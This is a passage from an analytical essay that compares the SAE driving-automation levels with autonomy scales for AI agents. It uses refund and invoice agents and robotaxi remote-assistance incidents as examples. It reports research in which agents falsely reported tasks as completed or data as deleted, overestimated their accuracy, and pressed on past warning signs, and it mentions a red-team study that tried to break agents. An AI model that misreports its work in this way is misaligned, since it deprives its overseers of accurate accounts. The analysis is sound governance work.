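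This is a very poor way to remove errors but quite a good way to measure them. After a month, the company knows that roughly 0.3% to 0.5% of the unflagged records are wrong, and it can compare that with the clerks' error rate to decide whether to keep the agent.

Sampling works much better if the errors are related. If all 40 errors come from one supplier whose new layout the agent misreads, the clerk has an 87% chance of finding at least one that day. She can then pull up the supplier's other invoices and correct the rest.

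An agent's own reports are of little use for finding silent errors. In Li's simulation, agents that had duplicated an action reported the task as completed 90% of the time, and in 80% of cases they also listed nothing as uncertain. Shapira and colleagues saw agents report that they had deleted confidential information when it was still accessible.

Comparing two independent records is more reliable. Every night, a simple program could match the payment service's list of refunds against the shop's customer records, and it would find the missing $120 entry because it checks every refund. It would not catch a refund that the customer obtained by lying if both systems recorded it correctly. The silent-error objection therefore remains strong for mistakes of judgement, and it applies to the refund agent as well as to open-ended ones. The deployer can measure how often these mistakes happen and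 limit the harm from each, but cannot rely on the agent to notice them.

### Whether agents ask for help

The 60% in the invoice example is an assumption, and a company would have to measure the actual figure for its own agent. Research from 2026 suggests it varies enormously between models.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out when an agent ought to ask. Suppose it has a probability *p* of being right, a mistake costs *c*ᵥ and asking a person costs *c*ₐ. Acting costs (1 − *p*)*c*ᵥ on average, so the agent should ask whenever

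*p* < 1 − *c*ₐ/*c*ᵥ

If a wrong invoice costs £20 to fix and a clerk's check costs £1, the agent should ask for a check whenever it is less than 95% sure the invoice is correct.

Researchers gave eight models cases from real records, such as loan applications and hotel bookings. Each model predicted the outcome and then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person. GPT-5-mini passed half its cases to a person when its accuracy was about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted how cautious it would be. In 66% of the combinations of model and type of case, the model overestimated its accuracy.

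GPT-5-mini made the right choice in 87% of cases, up from 65%, when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told it that a mistake was four times as bad as asking for help and let it reason for longer. A small model that they trained on worked examples of the calculation chose correctly in every test but one. But they had told this model how accurate its predictions were likely to be. Without that figure, it made one up and chose correctly only about 84% of the time. An invoice company would do better to measure the agent's accuracy on each type of invoice and have ordinary software send the types it often gets wrong to a clerk.

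These were single decisions without tools. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested agents that had to find the problem as they worked. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks that were identical except for one change, such as a missing detail or two sources that disagreed. The agent should complete one version and decline or ask about the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the 17 models completed 81% of the tasks they should have completed and declined only 59% of those they should not have completed.

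The agents were best at noticing a missing tool and worst at noticing conflicting evidence. In tasks where the problem appeared only partway through, 74% of the failures came from agents that carried on after a tool had returned the warning sign. An invoice agent failing this way would read two different totals and post one of them.

In another 18% of the attempts that should have ended in a refusal or a question, the agent took no harmful action but gave no useful explanation. In a shop, this means a case has stopped and nobody knows, much like a car parked in the dark without its hazard lights, though a benchmark can count it as a mild failure. Software should create the queue entry whenever a case ends without a recorded outcome, so that the handoff does not depend on what the agent writes.

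The tests covered many kinds of work, and the deployer of a narrow agent can remove some of these difficulties in advance. The models tested also date from mid-2026 or earlier, and newer ones may be better. However, models that got better at completing tasks did not reliably get better at declining the ones they should have. Successive Claude and Gemini models declined more of those tasks, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families completed more tasks and declined fewer.

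The more recent models Li tested did ask for help when they could see that they had no way to check whether an action had gone through. When a service offered no way to look up past actions, the stronger models called the simulated operator in 87% of the runs in which an action might have gone through, and duplicates were fairly rare, at 13%. When they could look up past actions but the records lagged, they relied on the records, and duplicates rose to 31%. An added safeguard had a similar effect on GPT-6 Sol. After the model received a notice that the software would verify repeated requests, it called the operator in 3% of runs with late requests, down from 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. Deployers who add a check should make sure that the agent still asks for help.

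Li also ran the unanswered-handoff test, in which the operator never replied. The duplicate rate stayed about the same, at 26% compared with 28%, so the operator's silence at least did not lead the agents to repeat more actions.

Shapira and colleagues studied agents with far fewer limits. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to break six agents that had email accounts, long-term memory and unrestricted access to the command line of their own machines. The researchers judged that the agents could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. The agents often asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own, but they did not dependably ask when it mattered. The study is weak evidence about a refund agent with three tools, because its agents were open-ended and a deliberate attempt to break agents shows what can go wrong but not how often.

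## Remote support for robotaxi fleets

An AI agent that asks for help needs someone to answer. Robotaxi companies have had to arrange this for thousands of cars. People who think the differences between driving automation and AI agents are overstated cite these companies to argue that if nobody has to watch each car, nobody has to watch each agent. Whether the example supports them depends on what the remote staff do and when.

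### Three remote roles

News reports often call all remote work on driverless cars "teleoperation". SAE International avoids the word because people use it inconsistently, and defines three separate roles:

| Role | What the person does | Who is driving | Counterpart for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistant | Gives information or advice when a driverless vehicle meets something it cannot manage | The vehicle | A colleague answers a question and the agent finishes the case |
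| Remote driver | Steers, brakes or accelerates in real time | The person, for as long as she has control | A colleague takes over the case and pays the refund herself |
| Remote fallback-ready user | Waits for a Level 3 vehicle's request to intervene, then becomes a remote driver | The vehicle, until she takes over | A colleague on duty has to finish any case the agent drops, within a set time |

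The remote fallback-ready user's job is the hardest of these to do from a distance. Someone in the driver's seat notices a burst tyre by feeling the car pull to one side, but a remote user knows only what the vehicle transmits.

A person's role depends on what they are doing at a given moment. Someone who stands beside her car and holds down a button on the key while the car parks itself is a remote driver, because she watches for obstacles and can stop the car by letting go. A police officer who tells drivers over a loudspeaker to ignore a stop sign is not a remote driver, even if a driverless car obeys him. One employee may change roles during a single trip.

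A remote assistant may give the vehicle revised goals or tasks as well as answer its questions. In one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle cannot find a way around unannounced roadworks, so the assistant gives it a new path to follow. Choosing a trip's destination or start time is a dispatcher's work, even if the same person does both jobs.

This leaves room for much of what a shop's staff would do. If the refund agent does not know whether a customer wants to return a kettle or claim on its warranty, an employee can tell it to treat the case as a warranty claim and let it continue. The distinction is less useful for a coding agent, because its user may revise the goal every few minutes and so be giving assistance and deciding the destination at the same time.

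### From the car's question to its decision

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, replied for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, that its staff can only advise and that the truck acts on a suggestion only if it can do so safely. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, described a request in more detail in its own letter:

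1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a question. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Software passes the question to a free assistant who holds a certificate for that kind of request.
3. The car continues to drive and make its own decisions while it waits. Most of the time it settles the question before anyone answers.
4. Otherwise the assistant replies, on average within seconds of the request.
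5. The car checks the advice against its surroundings and follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The assistant returns to a shared pool and takes the next question, probably from a different car.

Waymo gave an example in which an assistant suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, the assistant proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so.

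At a crowded pick-up point, a Motional car stops and sends its remote assistant both a description of the situation and its own plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as changing lanes twice to get past the blockage. May Mobility's assistants approve or suggest choices that may take a car outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. Their role is very similar to that of a clerk who approves a refund that an AI agent may not issue by itself.

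### What the companies disclosed

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The median one-way delay between a car and a remote centre was about 150 milliseconds for US centres and 250 milliseconds for overseas ones. These delays cover only transmission, and most of the seconds that an answer takes are spent on the person's reading and thinking. About half the staff work in the Philippines, but those who deal with collisions and the police are all in the United States.

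Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* combines the seven letters with answers to follow-up questions:

| Company | Can remote staff move the vehicle themselves? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
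| Waymo | They can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms overseas |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla's staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and every other option has failed. Tesla allows this so that a car stuck in a bad place doesn't have to wait for a first responder or Tesla's field staff. Under J3016, this is remote driving, which does not by itself take the car out of Level 4. SAE International gives the example of a Level 4 delivery vehicle that breaks down, parks itself and then returns to its yard under a remote driver.

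Tesla's remote operators can also change the car's destination, which is dispatching. They therefore have all the remote jobs that apply to a Level 4 car, and an outsider can't tell from the title "remote assistance operator" which one they are doing.

Waymo's 2 mph tool is designed to move a stopped car a short distance, at fixed steering angles, from a high-speed road to the shoulder. Waymo maintains that it has never used remote driving, and Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the company had not used the tool outside training. If Waymo does use it, whether that counts as remote driving will be debatable, since a person will be deciding when the car moves.

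All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests would reveal little about its system, because the car resolves most of them alone. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the number of answers the cars used. Motional disclosed that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, which shows that the mix of requests changed but not whether the total rose or fell.

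Robotaxis often pull over if their connection to remote staff fails. Markey's office criticizes the companies for this, taking it as evidence that they rely on those staff. The companies do rely on staff to complete some trips, but a Level 4 vehicle is supposed to pull over without help, and one that stayed in its lane waiting for an answer would be much more worrying.

The office is also right that nobody has established how much delay is safe for remote assistance. It cites research in which a 300-millisecond delay could make remote driving dangerous, but someone steering a car needs more current images than someone advising one. The delay matters less when the car is stationary and remains responsible for avoiding collisions.

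### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes the sequence of events.

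The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, who replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

These findings are preliminary, and the board has not determined the probable cause. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) therefore overstates them, although no one disputes that the remote assistant gave the wrong answer. Markey's office asks whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated pictures. A missing licence is unlikely to explain the error, because the staff without US licences work overseas and this assistant did not. A split-second delay is also unlikely to explain it, because the car was stationary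 and the bus was still showing its signals when the car moved off.

As Markey's office argues, the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars reject dangerous advice. But that assurance is probably more reliable for some kinds of advice than for others. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors, as it did with the cyclist. It has much more trouble checking the answer to a question it asked because it was unsure.

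The same applies to an agent. The shop's £100 limit would still stop a £150 refund that a clerk approved by mistake, but no software limit will catch the mistake if the agent asks whether a customer's message describes an injury and the clerk wrongly replies "No". The shop could ask a second person, or have the agent ask again when the answer contradicts strong evidence, such as the word "scalded" in the message.

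A short question may also leave out information the person needs. A clerk who sees "Is this receipt valid?" with a picture of the receipt may approve it without learning that the customer has used it before. The clerk is more likely to catch this if the agent sends the whole case, but the wait is longer.

Waymo responded publicly to the January case in general terms. According to School Bus Fleet, the company told the television station KXAN that it was cooperating with the investigators and would remain "a committed and collaborative party". It was also testing its cars with the school district's buses to understand their lighting patterns.

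*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the Austin school district counted five more incidents in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated its software to fix the problem. The district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, announced a voluntary software recall and pointed to the company's record of 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The January case came a month later.

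In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Only the January case has a published account of what a remote assistant did, so there isn't enough evidence to blame remote staff for the others.

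### How far 70 people can go

Waymo had about 43 cars for every person on duty. If each request took one minute of a person's time, the 70 people on duty could answer one request per car about every 43 minutes.

Waymo's weekly totals give the same ceiling in a more useful form. Its cars drive over four million miles and provide over 400,000 rides a week. A week has 10,080 minutes, so the fleet covers about 400 miles and completes about 40 rides every minute. At 70 answers a minute, the staff could give at most:

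- one answer for every 5.7 miles
- about 1.8 answers per ride

This estimate assumes that every assistant is always busy and that none is dealing with a collision, so the true rate must be lower if answers take a minute. But Waymo says that an interaction typically lasts only seconds. If cars needed an answer every mile, each assistant would have about 10 seconds per answer, which is not obviously impossible. The staffing figures therefore aren't enough to determine how much help the cars need without the numbers that the companies withheld.

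A shared pool of staff works because cars usually need help at different times. Suppose each of the 3,000 cars has a 1% chance of requesting help in any given minute, independently of the others. The staff would get an average of 30 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of about 5.4 (√(3,000 × 0.01 × 0.99)). More than 70 requests in a minute would be over seven standard deviations above the average and would practically never happen.

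The calculation fails when one event affects many cars. If a power cut made 500 cars send a request in the same minute, requests from other cars would still occupy 30 of the 70 staff, and the remaining 40 would need more than 12 minutes to clear the queue. If the power cut kept producing 40 new requests a minute, the queue would not shrink.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service in the area, had its cars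 pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The company's remedy was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively, which means asking for confirmation less often. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures.

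There may have been other causes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, which would have stopped some cars from contacting anyone. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written mostly before Waymo published its explanation, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith also considered that the cars might have rejected the assistants' suggestions, or that the company had no good system for ranking and assigning requests when there were more than its staff could handle. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrive can then be the wrong policy, because a blocked car can't act on an answer until the car in front of it moves.

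In its account, Waymo confirms the backlog but does not mention how it ranked requests. Philip Koopman, one of the two engineers behind the checklist for operational design domains, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

Smith also says that a car should arguably count as Level 3 if it pauses in an active lane while waiting for help in a way that a human driver would not. For years he has pushed for J3016 to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He thinks the committee may rename this condition a "mitigated risk condition".

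A shop can face the same kind of rush. If a batch of 2,000 kettles turns out to be faulty, or the payment service goes down for an afternoon, the refund agent will pass hundreds of cases to staff at once, however rarely it asks for help in a normal week. Staff numbers based on a normal week will be too low. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when they cannot keep up. Similarly, the shop could have the agent accept fewer new cases, or have staff answer one question for the whole batch ("refund all kettles from this delivery") instead of 2,000 separate ones.

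The shop can also spread the work out. Suppose 480 cases arrive within an hour and each takes a clerk five minutes, for a total of 40 hours of work. The shop would need 40 clerks to answer them all within an hour, but only five to answer them within an eight-hour day.

### Guidance and rules

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group within SAE's network, published a best practice for remote assistance in 2023. Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme against it in 2025. According to Waymo, the auditors confirmed that the company followed the practice and checked that staff were assisting and not driving. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) followed on 25 August, five months after the NTSB's account of the Austin case. It covers how companies train, qualify and assess remote assistants,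 and the human factors that affect their performance.

This guidance addresses the right problem, since the assistant in Austin had a working connection and a simple question to answer. But it is an industry document that no company has to follow, and it is partly meant to increase public trust. Training also does not help with a queue of 500 cars.

Politicians have asked for binding rules. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that on 31 March 2026 Markey asked the road-safety regulator to investigate remote assistance and said he was drafting a bill. Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, had asked the Transportation Department to look into Waymo's staff in the Philippines. After the power cut, Missy Cummings of George Mason University called for regulation of robotaxi companies' use of remote help, according to Insurance Journal's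 *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). When Markey's office published its report, it had found no federal standards for remote assistance. Companies that deploy AI agents can therefore learn from a few years of remote support for robotaxis, but they have no tested rules to copy.

### Help before the act and review after it

Critics of the comparison with driving object that a person who supervises an agent may look at its work hours after it has finished. Robotaxi fleets look like a good answer to this, because their staff do not watch the cars and help many of them in turn. That makes the support shared and on call, but it is not asynchronous in the sense that matters to the critics. The car asks, a person answers within seconds, and only then does the car act on the answer. Agents' supervisors often work in a different order:

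| Arrangement | Who starts it | When the person looks | What she can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi asks a question | The car | Seconds later, before the car acts on the answer | The car's next move |
| The refund agent asks for approval | The agent | Minutes or hours later, before the payment | Whether the shop pays |
| A clerk checks invoices before Friday's payments | The company's schedule | Days after the agent posted them | The payment, but not decisions that colleagues have already based on the record |
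| A manager reviews last week's refunds | The company's schedule | Days after the payment | The agent's instructions for future cases |

Remote support for robotaxis is a precedent for the refund approval, because both the car and the agent wait for an answer before acting. It is not a precedent for the manager's weekly review, which begins after the refunds have been paid.

It does not support the manager's weekly review. She sees the refunds after the money has gone, and no one asked her to look. The longer she takes, the more often the agent can repeat a mistake. At 40 refunds an hour, an agent could get the same type of case wrong up to 240 times before a review six hours later.

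The invoice check lies between the two. It happens after the agent acts but before the most expensive consequence, so the number of hours matters less than whether the review comes before the effect the company could not easily undo. This objection, like the one about spreading errors, is therefore weaker when the company can hold the agent's output.

Fleets review events afterwards, but this is not part of the remote assistant's defined role. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit and slightly injured a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a remote assistant then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. No one working remotely could have prevented the collision in the time available, and Waymo does not expect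 its assistants to help avoid collisions.

The companies also check their staff's answers. Tesla audits a selection of remote sessions every week, and May Mobility turns badly handled requests into training simulations. These reviews improve later answers but cannot change the trip under review. They also start from requests for help, so they are a poor way to find mistakes that the car did not notice.

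In Austin, the school district reported cars illegally passing its buses, and the bus in the January case carried cameras that photograph vehicles that fail to stop. An outsider was therefore reviewing the cars' driving after the fact, using an independent record. No outsider keeps such a record of a shop's refund agent, so the shop would have to create one itself, for example by matching payments against returned goods.

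How a user sets up an open-ended agent determines whether she can review its work before it takes effect. A coding agent can work all night on a separate copy of a program, and its user can read the changes in the morning before adding them to the version that customers use. Her review is eight hours late by a remote assistant's standards, but it still comes before the changes reach customers. If the agent can update the live program directly, customers encounter its mistakes before she reviews the changes.

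## Role allocation and the numbered levels

A person who reads a coding agent's changes before release has a different role from one who reads them afterwards, even if they use the same agent. J3016's levels mostly describe roles like these, but Levels 4 and 5 divide the driving between person and system in the same way and differ only in domain. These two levels show most clearly that the committee chose to merge roles and domain into one scale.

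J3016's levels combine the division of roles with the breadth of the domain, and Levels 1 to 4 assume a limited domain. No level fits a coding agent that accepts any request but waits for its user to approve every change, because its domain is almost unlimited and its role is closely supervised.

### Design intent

A level is based on how the maker designed the feature, so poor performance does not change it. According to SAE International, a Level 5 feature that meets one road it cannot handle is still Level 5. By the same logic, if a shop designs its refund agent so that a clerk checks each payment, checking is still the clerk's role even when she approves payments without reading them.

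This makes a level easy to abuse. Suppose the agent sends one clerk 960 refunds in an eight-hour day. She has 30 seconds for each, barely enough to open the order, yet the shop can truthfully say that it designed the process with human supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists such rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem. Carmakers partly address it with systems that monitor whether the driver is paying attention, which SAE International considers most useful at Levels 2 and 3. The shop could similarly time each approval and add a few refunds it knows are wrong to see whether the clerk stops them.

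SAE International also calls the levels nominal, meaning that the numbers are names, like those of bus routes, rather than grades. This is only partly convincing, because at each step from Level 0 to Level 4 the system keeps its existing tasks and takes on more, and the committee itself describes a "step-wise progression". The numbers therefore rank how much of the driving the system does, though not how well it drives.

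### Roles around the refund agent

J3016 has five roles for people: driver, passenger, fallback-ready user, dispatcher and remote assistant. The people around the refund agent fit these roles unevenly:

| Person or organisation | Part in a refund | Nearest J3016 role | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who starts the agent each morning | Checks that the order and payment systems work, then switches it on | Dispatcher | She may also write its instructions, which is closer to the manufacturer's work |
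| Colleague who answers the agent's questions | Tells it how to treat a case | Remote assistant | Her answer may take hours |
| Colleague who finishes a case | Decides and pays the refund herself | Driver | She starts from a written record after the agent has stopped |
| Colleague on duty for dropped cases | Must pick them up within a set time | Fallback-ready user | The shop needs her only if a dropped case cannot safely wait |
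| Manager | Reviews last week's refunds | None | J3016 has no role that begins after the trip |
| Customer | Asks for money and supplies the facts | Passenger, in part | Her interests may conflict with the shop's |
| Customer's bank | Receives the refund | None | It is a separate company with its own rules |

The colleague on duty needs to have her notifications switched on, but she does not have to watch the agent. SAE International distinguishes monitoring from being receptive, and points out that a person can notice a fire alarm without monitoring it.

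A clerk who approves refunds for an AI agent is close to a remote assistant if the agent asks her only about unusual cases. If she has to approve every refund, she does part of the routine checking and is more like the driver of a Level 2 car. Her position is safer than the driver's in one respect, because no refund goes out until she approves it, while a Level 2 car keeps moving when its driver looks away.

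J3016 also counts the vehicle's other systems, such as its brakes, as an actor alongside the person and the driving system. The shop's payment service resembles these other systems because it carries out the agent's orders. The comparison is weaker for the bank, which the shop did not choose and cannot repair.

### Customers and third parties

J3016 defines a passenger as a user in a vehicle who has no role in operating it. The refund customer has no authority over the agent either, but she and the shop may disagree about who should have the £40. A taxi passenger and the taxi company, by contrast, both want the car to arrive without a crash. The agent will give money away if it treats the customer as its employer and refuse honest claims if it treats her as an opponent.

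When a customer sends messages to an agent, she is more like another road user than a passenger. According to SAE International, a motorist who flashes her headlights to encourage a car to overtake does not become its remote driver, and neither does a pedestrian who announces her presence by radio, even though the car may take these signals into account. Likewise, if a customer writes "your manager has approved £500", the agent should treat her message only as information about the case.

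Passengers keep the power to stop a driverless vehicle. It may have an emergency lever that makes it park or stop in its path. If the vehicle also allows human driving, a Level 4 feature may delay handing over control until it is safe, for example until the car has left a convoy of closely spaced vehicles. For a customer seeking a refund from an AI agent, the equivalent is asking for a person. The shop could let the agent finish recording a payment it has already made before transferring her, as long as the agent cannot refuse the request.

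An agent's errors also affect people who don't use it. If the invoice agent files a supplier's bill under another company's name, the supplier waits for money because of software it did not choose and may not know about. Pedestrians likewise have no role in J3016, though critics have people like the supplier in mind when they say that an agent involves many parties and a car only a driver. Pedestrians appear in the standard mainly as something for the driver or the system to detect. It gives roles to people who use the vehicle or run the fleet, and leaves the protection of everyone else to the law.

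The objection is therefore a poor reason to think that J3016 fits cars but not agents. It is stronger as a point about the world outside the standard. A pedestrian struck by a car usually knows it at once, whereas the supplier sees only a late payment, which could have many causes. SAE International lists acting as the responsible contact for police and emergency services among a fleet operator's functions. A deployer could go further and record who an error would hurt, how they would find out and who they could ask to correct it.

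### Who answers for what an agent says

J3016's roles are technical, so they do not determine who is liable for a mistake. SAE International warns that "driver" and "operate" may have other meanings in law, though it intends the levels to help lawmakers with questions of scope. A role can show who was supposed to be watching, which a court may want to know, but that person may not be liable.

The obvious precedent for a support bot's false statement is the Air Canada chatbot case, in which the deployer bore the cost. This seems natural, because the customer was dealing with the airline and had no part in running the bot. A clerk's approval of the statement would probably have made little difference to the claim, since the clerk would also have been working for the airline. How a company divides work between its staff and its software matters a great deal inside the company, but much less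 to the people it deals with.

One case about a misleading statement offers little guidance on a dispute between a deployer and its software supplier, or on harm to a stranger who never spoke to the agent. *Levels of Autonomy*, the 2024 paper on liability, proposes its taxonomy because greater autonomy makes responsibility harder to assign. A level could help divide responsibility between supplier and deployer. Suppose a supplier sells the refund agent on the understanding that a clerk approves every payment, the shop removes that step to save time, and fraudsters take £5,000 in a day. The shop would have a weaker complaint than if the supplier had sold the agent as needing no supervision. However, a contract term requiring a clerk's approval would settle this as well as a numbered level would.

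### Scales made for agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by K. J. Kevin Feng and two colleagues at the University of Washington, keeps J3016's focus on roles. It has five levels, one for each part a user can play, and applies them to a single agent with the same model and tools throughout. The user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

- **L1, operator.** She plans and does the work, and the agent suggests search terms when she opens a browser.
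- **L2, collaborator.** She and the agent share out a plan, and she can take over the agent's part at any time.
- **L3, consultant.** The agent leads and asks for her views. She can pause it and request changes but cannot edit its work directly.
- **L4, approver.** The agent asks only when it cannot continue alone or needs her consent, for example when it meets a login page.
- **L5, observer.** The agent writes the whole report. She can read its logs and switch it off.

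This works well when one person delegates work to her own assistant. It fits the refund agent badly because the paper defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here is the customer. She is an approver, since she supplies missing details and agrees to the amount, but the scale omits the shop's clerks and managers unless the shop is treated as the user instead. J3016, although written for cars, distinguishes more of the people involved in a refund than this scale for agents does.

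The paper also departs from J3016 in how an outsider would check a level. It calls autonomy a design decision, but proposes that an independent body certify the level by testing. In the suggested test, the agent first works alone and is rated L5 if its success rate reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the tester gives it progressively more help until it passes. If a shop designed an agent to work alone and it completes 85% of its tasks, the same design would be L5 with a threshold of 80%, and L4 or lower with a threshold of 90%. The test would measure how much help the agent needs, which is useful to know but different from how much help its maker planned to give it.

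In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues instead score the code that runs an agent, based on the agent's impact and how much oversight it receives. Without processing any refunds, an inspector could read the refund agent's code to see whether the payment tool waits for a clerk's approval. This approach is closer to J3016's idea of design intent, but it would reveal less about an open-ended agent that decides for itself when to ask for approval.

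Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the SAE scale directly. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. At the lowest level, A.0, a system can act only as its principal (the person or group it acts for) dictates. They grade three other properties separately: efficacy (roughly, the power to affect the surroundings), goal complexity, and generality. Together the grades form a profile of a system, and they profile a Waymo car as well as chatbots.

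Generality has its own scale, so a narrow system such as the airport shuttle can score high on autonomy. But a grade for generality does not replace a stated domain, because it would not show that the refund agent stops at £100. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest that agents that only execute predefined workflows may need minimal oversight. The invoice agent is a counterexample, because it follows a fixed workflow but can still put the same mistake into hundreds of records.

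### Capability and permission

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, argue that scales modelled on SAE's often mix up what a system can do with what an organisation lets it do. They work at ExxonMobil and propose two numbers for each agent:

- Capability runs from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system able to run an entire operation.
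- Permission runs from A1 to A5, which they nickname "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off" after what the human does.

Reviewers rate capability first, and that rating sets the highest permission level available. They then choose a level whose risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company does not deploy the agent in its current form.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that ExxonMobil uses. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of C4 but runs at A3, with a person approving consequential actions, because a bad repair can corrupt data that other systems depend on. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but runs at A2, where it may only advise, because a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well. These examples show that the two ratings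 can differ for good reasons. They are weak evidence that the method reduces harm, since the paper gives no error rates or incident counts and leaves evaluation to future work.

The complaint about mixing ability with the division of work is partly valid for J3016 itself. A Level 4 label covers both the division of work and the car's ability to reach a safe stop without help, which is an advantage for passengers. But a company can let an agent work unsupervised without any reason to think it will stop safely, and calling that agent Level 4 would be wrong in J3016's terms.

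In the ExxonMobil scheme, Zheng and colleagues accept that a less capable system may deserve more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, but their table caps a system's permission level at its capability level. A simple airport shuttle does little reasoning or planning, so it would probably rate C1 or C2 and be limited to A1 or A2. It could not run driverless at either level, because a person must start each task at A1 and the system only advises at A2. The permission levels also combine the human's role with the scope of the work, which ranges from a single task at A1 to the whole organisation at A5. J3016 similarly merges roles and domain.

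Liu and colleagues use an agent's autonomy level to grade its risk. Their framework borrows the five user roles and rates L1 and L2 as low risk, L3 and L4 as medium and L5 as high. An L5 rating alone puts an agent in the highest tier. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes an agent that can only call a calculator and runs all day unsupervised. If its owner rated it L5, it would be in the same tier as an unsupervised agent that trades shares. The paper also warns that an L4 agent may be about as risky as an L5 one if it needs only a simple approval.

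### The refund and invoice agents on three scales

The scales classify the two example agents differently, and they also differ on which changes to the agents matter. In the middle column, the shop or company counts as the user.

| Design | J3016, by analogy | *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Permission level of Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund agent pays clear cases and queues the rest | Level 4 | L4 | A4 by human role, A3 by scope |
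| The same agent, but a clerk approves every refund | No matching level | L4 | A3 |
| The invoice agent posts matching invoices and holds the rest | Level 4 | L4 | A3 |
| The invoice agent posts a doubtful invoice and warns a clerk an hour before payment | Level 3 | L4 | A3, if an hour is enough to cancel the payment |

The user-role scale gives all four designs the same level because in each a person only resolves blockers or consents to actions. It misses the difference between holding a doubtful invoice and only warning about it, which J3016 captures through the fallback. When the clerk is away, a design that only warns can pay a fraudulent invoice that the other would have held.

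Only the ExxonMobil scheme highlights whether staff can reverse an action. It puts the ordinary invoice agent at A3 because a clerk can cancel a posted record before the company pays. The ordinary refund agent is harder to place. Nobody supervises its individual payments, which suggests A4, but it handles a single workflow, which suggests A3. It completes tasks that staff have defined, so its capability is probably C3, which would rule out A4. The shop would then have to add approvals or argue that its refund limits are an adequate safeguard.

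### Whether the number adds anything

The best argument for numbered levels is that they save time, which is one of the purposes SAE International gives for its own levels. A company with 300 agents to review cannot read every description with equal care, but it can use the numbers to sort them first. Engineers, lawyers and risk staff all take part in such reviews, and Zheng and colleagues kept to five levels partly so that all of them could use the scale.

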